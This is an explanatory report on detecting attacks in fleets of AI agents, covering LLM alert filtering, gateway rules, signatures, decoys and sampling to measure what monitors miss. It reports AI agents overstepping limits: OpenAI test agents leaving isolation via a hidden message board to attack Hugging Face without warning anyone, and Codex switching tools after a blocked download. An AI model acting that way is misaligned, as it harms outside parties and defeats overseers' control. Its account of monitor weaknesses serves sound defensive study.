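| Gemini 4, one reading | 3.3 | 12 of 39 | $1.99 |
| Gemini 4, with rare severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 9 of 39 | $1.52 |
| Gemini 4, as an agent with tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 | $2.91 |

When Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 read each alert once, both removed about 90% of the false positives, but Flash-Lite also removed 44% of the detected attacks and Gemini 4 removed 31%. Letting Gemini 4 investigate with tools kept three more attacks but nearly tripled the number of false positives that reached analysts.

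Canale's rates roughly illustrate what might happen at the invented company. If a model removed 90% of the 50,000 false message alerts and a third of the 47.5 true ones, 5,000 false alerts and about 32 true ones would remain. One alert in 157 would then be real, up from one in 1,050, but the queue would still be 35 times what the analysts could handle.

The same filter would be much more useful for the monitor that judges whole sessions. It would reduce about 1,000 false alerts to 100 and 9.5 true ones to 6.3, and the analysts could read all 106. Without the filter, they could read only 144 of about 1,010 alerts. They would find one or two malicious sessions a day if they chose alerts at random, and more if the alerts were ranked well. Still, a company with a long queue might reasonably accept a filter that loses a third of the attacks, because its analysts would otherwise not read the alerts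 for most of those attacks.

Because nearly all the alerts are false, a count of closed alerts hides such losses, just as accuracy hides missed attacks. In the message example, the model closes 45,000 false alerts and about 16 true ones, so 99.96% of its closures are correct. Intezer's software automatically closed 81.7% of AI-related alerts, but a figure like this doesn't show how many attacks a filter discards.

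Counting the attack alerts that the model wrongly closes is more informative, but one attack may raise several alerts. Canale counted an attack as lost only when it had no alert left. The two counts can give different results. The limits on closing prevented 14 of Flash-Lite's 31 wrong closures, almost half, but saved only six of the 17 attacks that would otherwise have been lost, about a third.

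### Limiting what the model may close

Canale recommends a pipeline that takes its alerts from the tuned graph fusion method that did best in his ranking tests. Fixed rules limit which alerts the language model may close. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model reads the rest and can close only those it labels "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

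Canale ran this pipeline with Gemini 4 in three simulated worlds (versions of the company with different events), each lasting two days. The pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks (61%), and analysts received alerts about all 127. The fixed rules sent alerts about 102 of them, and Gemini 4 passed on alerts about the other 25, which depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 also reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

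Canale then generated three new worlds without changing the design. The pipeline kept 57% of attacks, again at 5.8 false positives a day, but Gemini 4 lost four of the 23 attacks left for it to judge. Its earlier result of losing none of 25 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model that loses one attack in ten would still do that about 7% of the time. Across all six worlds, it lost four of 48 attacks, or about 8%. Its answers can also vary. When Canale resubmitted one attack's only alert unchanged, the model closed it after previously keeping it.

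The limits on closing only partly explain why Gemini 4 lost none of the 127 attacks detected in the first three worlds. Without the limits, it would have lost only four, because graph fusion usually raises several alerts about each attack. With them, it still closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert left open. At the invented company, a false approval that raises only one alert would not have this protection.

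The model also can't recover an attack that never raised an alert. The full pipeline was as weak on unfamiliar attacks as the ranking methods. In the first three worlds, the pipeline found 17% of unfamiliar attacks, compared with 88% of familiar types.

In a separate simulation, Canale let a model act on its verdicts by isolating suspicious accounts and computers. The model contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, while analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. Two of the model's 16 daily actions interrupted harmless activity. Automatic action therefore suits steps that are easy to reverse, such as holding a payment for an hour.

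### Two filters that make the same mistakes

A company might try to improve its filter by adding a second model. Suppose each model alone would close 90% of false alerts and a third of true ones. The table shows how many of the 50,000 false and 47.5 true message alerts would remain.

| Rule for closing an alert | If the models err independently | If they make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Either model judges it harmless | 500 false, 21 true | 5,000 false, 32 true |
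| Both models judge it harmless | 9,500 false, 42 true | 5,000 false, 32 true |

If the two models err independently, the company can use them to get either far fewer false alerts or far fewer missed attacks. If they make the same mistakes, the second model adds expense without improving the results.

Real models are somewhere in between, and often closer to making the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how short texts relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A group of 100 people had labelled each item. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of *φ*, the models are worth about this many independent votes:

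independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

In one set of 1,000 items, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models' votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Many items were ambiguous even to people, so the correlation may differ for security alerts.

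*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Combining two leading models from one developer may therefore help little.

Combining different methods of investigation can catch more attacks even when they all use the same model. The five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested all missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five methods did would have caught the other 199, or 88%, compared with 60% for the best single method, but it would also have produced 143 false alarms.

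Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check on what coding agents do, uses the same model for up to two readings of each action. The model first gives only a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking the action. If it flags the action, it reads the same text again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the second reading reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of missed violations from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

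The second reading corrects many hasty judgements but adds no new facts. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A second reading might also miss the false bank account in the invoice example. Looking up the account in the purchasing database would be more useful because it adds evidence that the messages lack.

### What it costs to read everything

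Canale's model calls cost from $0.0008 each with Flash-Lite to $0.009 with Gemini 4. Reading each of the invented company's 50,000 message alerts once would cost $40 to $450 a day, while making one call for each of its 5 million messages would cost $4,000 to $45,000 a day. Investigations cost more. AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert with GPT-4.1, which would come to roughly $5,500 a day for the message alerts and $110 for the session alerts.

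A company can also run a small model itself. Canale trained one that sorted 11 alerts a second on a single H100, a processor for AI work that costs about $95 a day to reserve. If each message took as long as an alert, six H100s could read all 5 million messages for about $570 a day.

The quality of such a model depends heavily on its training. After one pass through a set of labelled alerts, Canale's model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack that it had not seen in training. A second pass reduced this to 13%. In the full pipeline, the model trained with two passes missed none of the 25 attacks that reached it, but it let through 10.2 false positives a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

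Canale also tried adding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, after the first pass. In six runs, the resulting models wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of the alerts about unfamiliar attacks. The reward may have encouraged this. Closing a false alert earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1, while sending an attack for review earned 0.5 and sending a false alert earned nothing. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it for review earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher on average whenever *p* is below 40%. At the invented company, where only one message alert in 1,050 is real, that reward would favour closing almost everything. Canale could not confirm this explanation, and a larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

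Falling prices strengthen the case for having a model read all traffic. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. At roughly four characters per token, the invented company's 10 gigabytes of daily messages come to 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them once at $0.50 per million tokens would cost about $1,250. Rereading each session after every new message, to stop a payment in time, would cost about 25 times as much unless the software reused its earlier work.

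A model that reads everything can catch attacks that all other detectors miss, and it doesn't tire as people do. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long a session lasted. Auto mode already checks most actions that could do harm, but it skips edits within the user's project and the use of tools listed as safe.

Auto mode also checks work that one agent delegates to another. The first check has to happen when the coordinator hands over the task, because the coordinator's instruction looks like a user's request once it reaches the helper. When the helper finishes, the model reviews everything the helper did, in case something it read during the task compromised it. If the review finds a problem, the coordinator receives the results with a warning.

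Cheaper reading would still leave too many false alerts. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the invented company would get 400 false alerts a day even if the model judged whole sessions. The company's own rate would differ, but 400 is well above its budget of 144. A sensible compromise would be to have a cheap model read every session once and a more capable agent investigate the few hundred it flags. At AIDA's price, investigating 400 sessions would cost about $44 a day. The company would still need to test how many real attacks the two stages combined dismissed, since an agent that repeats the first model's mistakes would add little.

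## Rules and decoys that raise few false alarms

Detectors and language models have to infer from an agent's messages or behaviour whether something is wrong. A company can avoid some of this guesswork by setting rules in advance for whom each agent may contact, what its messages may contain and how far it may delegate. If an agent breaks a rule, the company can establish that without a baseline of normal behaviour, though the cause may still be an innocent mistake.

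### A purchasing agent with two partners

Suppose the invented company has a purchasing agent that may send only order requests, and only to two agents, one that buys office supplies and one that buys computers. A request has four fields, none of which allows free text: a catalogue number, a quantity from 1 to 50, a delivery address that must be one of the company's own offices, and the requester's employee number. Every agent signs its messages, and the two buying agents may not delegate orders.

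A gateway checks each message against these rules and refuses to deliver any that breaks one. If an attacker takes control of one of the company's agents, the rules stop some attacks but not others:

| Attempt | Outcome | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent asks the payment agent for a transfer | Refused, not a listed partner | Yes |
| The purchasing agent forwards a hidden instruction to the supplies agent | Refused, no field can hold it | Yes |
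| Another agent sends an order in the purchasing agent's name | Refused, wrong signature | Yes |
| The supplies agent gives the order to a helper | Refused, too many delegations | Yes |
| The purchasing agent orders 50 laptops for an office where an accomplice collects them | Delivered | No |

The first four attacks are impossible as long as every message goes through the gateway, and each attempt raises an alert that always reflects a real breach. Other attacks are also impossible but leave nothing to report. For example, if the purchasing agent has no email tool, it can't email the price list to a competitor.

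The laptop order gets through because ordering laptops is the agent's job. A spending limit or a message asking the named employee to confirm might stop it. The agent could also hide information in the quantities it orders.

*LLM-X* (2026) describes a similar system, in which people's personal agents negotiate with one another using fixed formats for offers, acceptances and other messages. A gateway checks each message against its format before delivering it. The paper says these checks also reduce prompt injection, but this depends on what the fields allow. If the order request had a comments box, a hidden instruction would fit in it.

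### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that the sender calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it, but only someone with the key can produce it. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers signatures in its guidance for agent systems. *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* explains that ordinary encryption protects a message only in transit, so somebody could alter it while it waits in a queue, but a signature would reveal the change. AWS advises receivers to reject any message that fails the check. It also advises operators to use separate keys for groups of agents with different levels of trust, so that one stolen key doesn't expose every agent. Within one such group, AWS considers encryption and a login usually enough.

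Signatures could prevent the false approval in step 10 of the invoice session. If the payment agent requires the employee's own signature, the coordinator can't invent an approval. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check on simulated tasks such as expense payments. When the proof of approval was invalid, two of four language models still requested the action in 52% and 54% of trials. The tool checked the proof itself and carried out none of these requests. Because the check is built into the tool, this result would hold for any model.

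But a valid signature doesn't make a claim true. In another of their tests, a false claim passed whenever the attacker controlled enough approved signers. Requiring two signatures out of three forces an attacker to compromise two signers instead of one, but it may also prevent useful work. Under that rule, one model chose the requested action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

In an example from *PCM* (2026), one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. A signature on the request proves which agent sent it, but not that the customer is owed a refund. The paper proposes attaching signed log records that support each claim. In the invoice session, the coordinator would have to attach the purchasing database's record of the supplier's account, which would expose the false number.

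A signature also doesn't show that the signer had permission. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, simulated an attacker who controlled a reviewing agent and had its signing key. Checking signatures alone was no better than having no protection, and every unsafe action went ahead. A separate list of permitted actions stopped them all.

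### Trust zones and unexpected routes

Writing a partner list for each of 5,000 agents is a lot of work. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends sorting agents into zones by risk, such as public, internal and privileged, and documenting the permitted routes between them. The network should block all other routes. Each agent should check who is calling, because an agent that can reach the payment agent may still have no right to instruct it.

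AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends mapping which agents actually communicate. Software compares the map with the documented routes and raises an alert if a new connection appears. The alert can reveal a network setting that wrongly let a message through. The guidance also recommends alerts for unusual message rates, but those depend on a baseline and will produce more false alarms.

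Controlling routes may achieve little if attacks use permitted ones. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed checks on routes, message formats and agents' capabilities across six sets of simulated attacks. With one OpenAI model, these checks reduced the share of successful attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%, which is within the margin of error. Adding language models that judged the content of messages and actions reduced the share to 4.8%. Two of the six sets involved single agents, which have no routes to other agents. Another AI system also wrote the rules, and carefully written ones might do better. Still, the results suggest that a partner list is unlikely to replace a company's other detectors.

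Rules can be more useful if they track information from one agent to the next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which can base a decision on where data came from, even if several agents have handled it. A rule against paying accounts whose numbers came from a document would stop the payment to the false bank account, even though every message took a permitted route.

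### Limits on delegation and their cost

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that narrows permissions with each delegation. A helper receives only the permissions that both the delegating agent and the helper's own role have:

helper's permissions = delegator's permissions ∩ role's permissions

Suppose the purchasing agent may read the catalogue and place orders, and it delegates to a helper whose role allows reading the catalogue and sending email. The helper may then only read the catalogue. It also inherits every prohibition on the purchasing agent. Neither agent can raise the limit on the number of delegations.

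The system can also prohibit combinations of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential file and then sending something outside the company. Muruaga tested this by making agents attempt an attack after their first legitimate action, as if an attacker fully controlled them. The limits stopped every attempt to send data or money out, whereas 75% to 100% of these attempts succeeded without them, depending on the kind of work. Of the 609 attacks of all kinds, 18 still succeeded despite the limits. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the legitimate task, much like the laptop order, and the other four used a combination that nobody had prohibited.

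Such omissions can be serious. In a separate test of data theft, removing one prohibited pair from the list raised the attackers' success rate from 0% to 39.9%.

The limits also prevented useful work. Muruaga measured how often agents completed their users' tasks when risky actions were refused outright, and when a simulated person could approve them:

| Tasks | No limits | Risky actions refused | Risky actions approved |
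|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack, a messaging service | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all 949 test cases, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points without approvals and by 8.6 points with them. The smaller loss assumes someone reviews the risky actions, but people approve such requests too readily, as Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command showed.

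The layout of a fleet also affects how many tool calls a rule might block. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule under which an agent that receives sensitive information counts as sensitive from then on, as does every agent it passes information to, so restrictions spread during a task. They spread further when all messages went through a coordinator than when agents were linked directly, because the coordinator picked up every restriction and passed it on. In a task of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, using a coordinator added about five percentage points to the share of calls that the rule might block.

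Linking all agents directly also has a drawback, because it creates more links to monitor. The shortest partner list is therefore not always the best.

### Strict limits where damage would be large

Many agents are useful because nobody has to plan their work in advance. A research agent may need to find a specialist its operator has never heard of and explain an unusual problem to it. *LDP* (2026) argues that agents should be able to discover one another, compare abilities and costs, and negotiate how they communicate. Restricting agents to a fixed list of partners and four-field messages would prevent most of this.

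In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) accept that fixed rules alone don't suit agents. A rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but it can't detect when the agent shares too much with an approved one. They propose using fixed rules for clear-cut, high-stakes actions and a language model for cases that depend on context. The invented company could apply strict rules to payments, passwords and messages to outsiders, and let its research agents write to one another freely.

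This is a reasonable compromise, but a low-risk agent can still cause a high-risk action, as the invoice reader does when it passes on the false bank account. The strict rules therefore have to cover what the payment agent accepts as well as which agents can make payments.

### Stale lists, exceptions and blocked work

Partner lists need constant maintenance. If the invented company replaces 50 of its agents each day and takes a day to add the new ones to its lists, the gateway could refuse all 50,000 messages the new agents send that day. That is as many false alerts as the company's first monitor raised. Grouping the refusals by missing entry would leave 50 alerts, and these could go to the team that maintains the lists instead of the security analysts.

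Entries for retired agents are easier to overlook because they don't stop any work. An attacker who sets up an agent under an old name might inherit its access. AWS recommends automatic checks for settings that no longer match the documented routes.

Exceptions accumulate in the same way. Someone might let the purchasing agent contact the payment agent for one urgent order and forget to remove the permission, just as analysts forget to remove exclusions from detection rules. The company could give every exception an expiry date.

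Having a language model write the rules saves work but can leave gaps. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) discusses ControlValve, a defence in which a model drafts the permitted paths before a task begins. If the model makes those paths too broad, the gap remains for the whole task.

Rules that are too strict create extra alerts. If limits stopped 8.6% of the invented company's 100,000 daily sessions and each stop raised an alert, its analysts would get 8,600 alerts a day, about 60 times what they can review. Muruaga's test cases all contained attacks, so the limits might stop fewer ordinary sessions, but even a hundredth of that number would use more than half the alert budget.

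A blocked agent may also try another method. The Hacker News (2026) describes a case from the security company Sophos in which OpenAI's Codex tried to download a genuine Python installer with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Security software blocked the download, so Codex switched to a second such tool. An analyst would see two suspicious actions and a change of method, which is also how a human intruder behaves.

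Telling the agent why its action was refused may prevent some of these attempts. MAS-Guard, the system Kachuee and colleagues tested, can send an agent feedback so that it corrects a mistake, and reserve blocking for clear violations.

### Decoys

A decoy is something that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it deserves attention. Bourke and Grzelak's *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* lists fake credentials, database records and internet addresses as examples. Security staff often call such decoys honeytokens or canary tokens. The invented company could put a fictitious supplier in its purchasing database, or list a "backup payment agent" that raises an alert when anyone contacts it. The company Thinkst (2026) offers a decoy for AI agents, a fake tool server that an operator adds to a configuration file. It can raise an alert when an agent connects to the server or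 only when the agent calls it.

Decoys show promise on ordinary websites. *Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which Han and colleagues added decoys to a web application and recorded no false alarms in seven months of real use. In a hacking contest, 56% of 150 participants triggered at least one decoy.

If an attacker picks one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* decoys, the probability of picking a decoy is

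*k* / (*m* + *k*)

An agent that picks one credential at random from two real ones and eight decoys has an 80% chance of picking a decoy. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which calculates the probability this way, warns that it can fall sharply if something about the real credentials distinguishes them from the decoys. A harmless agent that tries credentials at random has the same chance of picking a decoy.

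Agents are more likely than people to set off a decoy by accident. Sophos found a coding agent decrypting a browser's stored credentials, almost certainly as part of harmless work. An agent that searches every file for a working password will eventually find the fake one. ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* notes that companies' own automated systems can also set off decoys.

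Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on small language models that tried to export protected records. When a real key was exposed, the attacking agent used it and ignored the decoys elsewhere. When Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one, 19 of 20 attacking agents used the fake key and lost access. Removing the real key without adding a decoy prevented just as many thefts, so the decoy only helped to identify the attacker.

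In a later test with several agents, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one, used it instead and was locked out. Another legitimate agent saw the fake key and left it alone. Two cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but they show why decoys are hard to place. A decoy works best on the attacker's path, but harmless agents may take the same path.

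The usefulness of decoys depends heavily on how often harmless sessions touch them. Suppose half of the invented company's ten daily malicious sessions touch a decoy. If one harmless session in 10,000 does too, analysts get about ten false alerts and five real ones a day, a far better ratio than any detector described so far would give them on this traffic. If one in 100 does, they get 1,000 false alerts a day, and decoys lose that advantage.

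The company can measure the false alarm rate by running the decoys for a few weeks without acting on the alerts. It can also set the decoys to trigger a response only when an agent uses a credential, since an agent that copies a whole folder of passwords may never try most of them. Ghifiardi recommends an easily reversed response and suspended agents for 15 minutes, which gives an analyst time for a ten-minute check before the agent can continue.

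## Checking what the monitor misses

A company can't tell from the number of alerts whether its monitor is finding attacks. The invented company's session monitor raises about 1,000 false alerts and 9.5 true ones a day. If it stopped detecting attacks, the total would fall by less than 1%. Nobody would notice the drop, because the daily number of false alerts would typically vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) even if they occurred independently.

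A day with few alerts is hard to interpret. Agents may have had less work, someone may have switched off a noisy rule, or half the logs may have stopped arriving. Salesforce's figure of fewer than 30 alerts a day is ambiguous for the same reasons.

To find out what the monitor misses, the company can plant test attacks, read random samples of unflagged traffic, and trace known incidents back through the logs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar combination of checks on OpenAI's own agents: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system.

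### Planting test attacks

Staging attacks on a copy of the system tests the detector. Planting them in live traffic also tests the logs, the ranking, the language model that closes alerts, and the analysts. The invented company could create a fictitious supplier, send invoices in its name, and have the false bank account belong to the company itself so that no money is lost. Suppose it plants 60 attacks over three months:

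| Stage | Planted attacks that got this far |
|---|---|
| The logs recorded every relevant step | 57 |
| A detector raised an alert | 48 |
| The alert stayed in the analysts' queue after filtering and ranking | 36 |
| An analyst escalated it | 30 |
| The analyst did so before the payment went out | 18 |

The detector caught 84% of the attacks it could see, but the company stopped only 30% of them in time. Nine of the 42 failures were attacks the detector missed. Filtering and ranking lost another 12, and an analyst escalated 12 more too late, so a better detector might not be the best purchase.

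Sixty tests give only a rough estimate of how often analysts escalate planted attacks. They escalated half, but their true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Halving that margin would take four times as many tests. Even if they had escalated all 60, the true rate could still be as low as 95%.

Planted attacks also cover only the types of attack the testers thought of, and Canale's results show how much worse a monitor can do on unfamiliar types. Analysts may learn to recognise the tests, for example if every fictitious supplier has a newly registered address. The testers should vary such details and keep the schedule secret from the analysts. But one manager has to know the schedule, so that nobody suspends a real supplier or calls the police over a test.

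### Reading random samples

A random sample of unflagged messages can reveal attacks that nobody thought to plant. Suppose analysts read 3,000 such messages and find nothing malicious. If 0.1% of unflagged messages were malicious, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the share is below about 0.1%. With 5 million messages a day, the monitor could still be missing up to about 5,000 malicious ones daily.

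For a clean sample of *n* messages, the 95% upper bound is roughly

highest plausible share = 3 / *n*

| Clean messages read | Highest plausible share | Malicious messages a day still possible | Reading time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 8 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 83 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 833 hours |

The invented fleet has only 50 malicious messages a day. If the monitor missed all of them, a random sample of 3,000 messages would still contain none of them 97% of the time. A sample that small could reveal a very large outbreak, but it can't distinguish a good monitor from a useless one. The monitor's assumed recall of 95% means it misses no more than 2.5 malicious messages a day. Confirming that would take a sample of about 6 million messages, all of them clean, which is more than the fleet sends in a day.

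Finding even one malicious message among 3,000 would be alarming, because the best estimate would then be about 1,700 malicious messages a day, with a plausible range of 40 to 9,000.

The company can pool its samples over time. Reading 3,000 messages a day for 100 days gives a sample of 300,000, but the bound then applies to the average over those 100 days. The sample could easily miss every message from an attack that lasted one afternoon.

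The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every malicious message they see. If they recognise only half, the upper bound for the clean sample of 3,000 doubles to 10,000 malicious messages a day. Ten seconds is enough to spot a crude hidden instruction, but nobody could spot the false bank account in the invoice example without seeing the rest of the session. Sampling whole sessions solves this problem but takes much longer. To show that the monitor misses no more than ten malicious sessions among the 100,000 each day, readers would have to check about 30,000 sessions and find nothing malicious, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each.

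A language model could read the sample far more cheaply than analysts could. But if the same model also sorts the alerts, it may miss the same attacks again, and the sample will seem to contain fewer attacks than it does. Analysts could check the model by reading some of the sample themselves.

### Sampling more heavily from risky traffic

The company can get more from the same reading time by concentrating on messages that could do the most damage. Suppose 5% of its messages, or 250,000 a day, concern payments, passwords or outsiders, and that 40 of the 50 malicious messages are among them. The table compares two ways of choosing 3,000 messages, again assuming that the monitor misses every attack:

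| | Sample spread evenly | Sample mostly from risky traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Risky messages read | 150 | 2,400 |
| Other messages read | 2,850 | 600 |
| Chance of finding a malicious message in one day | 3% | 32% |
| Chance of finding one in five days | 14% | 85% |
| Malicious risky messages a day still possible after one clean sample | 5,000 | 310 |
| Other malicious messages a day still possible | 5,000 | 24,000 |

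With the second method, the company is much more likely to discover within a week that the monitor is failing. It also gets a far tighter bound on malicious messages in the risky traffic, although it learns less about everything else. To bound malicious messages in the risky traffic at 50 a day, the company would need to read 15,000 messages and find none malicious, which would take about five shifts instead of more than a hundred.

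Anyone estimating a total from such a sample has to correct for the uneven selection. A malicious message found in the risky traffic stands for about 104 messages (250,000 / 2,400), while one found elsewhere stands for about 7,900. The company should still read some ordinary traffic, because its idea of what is risky may be wrong and an attacker may know which traffic it checks most.

Alerts that the language model closed are another good place to look for missed attacks. In the earlier example, the model closed about 45,000 false message alerts and 16 true ones, so roughly one closed alert in 2,800 was a mistake. Among messages that the monitor never flagged, only about one in 2 million is malicious. An analyst is therefore about 700 times as likely to find a missed attack in a random closed alert as in a random unflagged message. However, checking closed alerts won't find attacks that never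 raised an alert.

### Tracing known incidents

When a company learns of an attack from an employee, a supplier or the victim, it can trace the related messages to find where the monitoring failed. The logs may lack the message, the detector may not have flagged it, or someone may have closed the alert. The company can't tell from these cases how often attacks go unnoticed, because it only traces attacks that somebody noticed.

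The result also depends on how investigators select the records. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR then chose random messages from the agents' unsanctioned message board and tried to find the agents that had written them. This check, which OpenAI repeated on a larger sample, showed that those transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

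OpenAI then supplied transcripts from every agent it could identify as having used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR tried to trace another 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them. It linked six more to an agent in the set and could not attribute the last one. METR concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is plausible, but one failure in a sample of 100 can't rule out that about 5% came from other agents.

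The invented company could test its logs the same way. It could take 100 random payments from the bank's records, which its agents can't edit, and try to trace each one back to an employee's request.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

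The attackers ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of the agents seems to have warned anyone, though METR found between three and six that briefly considered alerting a person.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
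| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of a shared software service | Responders discovered that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and fixed the weakness |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
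| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | None reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI connected the two events and informed Hugging Face |

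Hugging Face detected the attack on its side before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to a language model that sorts its security alerts and to the combination of several signals. The attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests that Hugging Face's response may have been slower than it wanted, even though its detector worked.

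### Which failure occurred

OpenAI uses language models to monitor its agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but did not run on the tests involved in the incident. IT Brief UK had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic from internal coding agents went unmonitored. The two statements are compatible because the figure for coding agents doesn't include tests run elsewhere.

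The security tools that covered the test environment raised alerts in June and July, but OpenAI reports none between 8 and 13 July, when the agents regained internet access and attacked Hugging Face. The tools probably missed activity within their coverage as well as outside it, since they had flagged earlier activity in the same environment.

OpenAI also had warnings that it did not act on, or acted on too narrowly. Staff investigated the June alert, identified the message board and let the test continue. In July they fixed the weakness they had found, but the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post published the same day that they "should have".

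Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that an important alert got lost among others, or describes a backlog, unread alerts or tired staff. Responders investigated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The published evidence therefore doesn't support calling this a case of alert fatigue, but it doesn't rule that out, because OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff received or how long they spent on the 27 June alert. OpenAI is also the only source on its response to the warnings, since METR agreed not to examine safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation.

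A simpler possible explanation for the June decision is that staff mistook the network scan for part of the test, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack software. Even an analyst who reads such an alert carefully can close it if nobody has defined which behaviour is unacceptable during a hacking test.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, emphasises that OpenAI divided responsibility between groups. Researchers saw odd behaviour by a model, security staff saw suspicious network activity, and service operators saw a software fault. Singh argues that more reviewers would not have helped unless someone combined their findings and had the authority to stop the tests. He also compares the decision to resume testing with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which engineers and managers had repeatedly accepted technical problems as manageable. He recommends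 that a safety team review every group's evidence before a test restarts. Divided responsibility fits the timeline better than a shortage of reviewers does, although the reasoning of the staff involved has not been published.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for monitoring at 20% during development.

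OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

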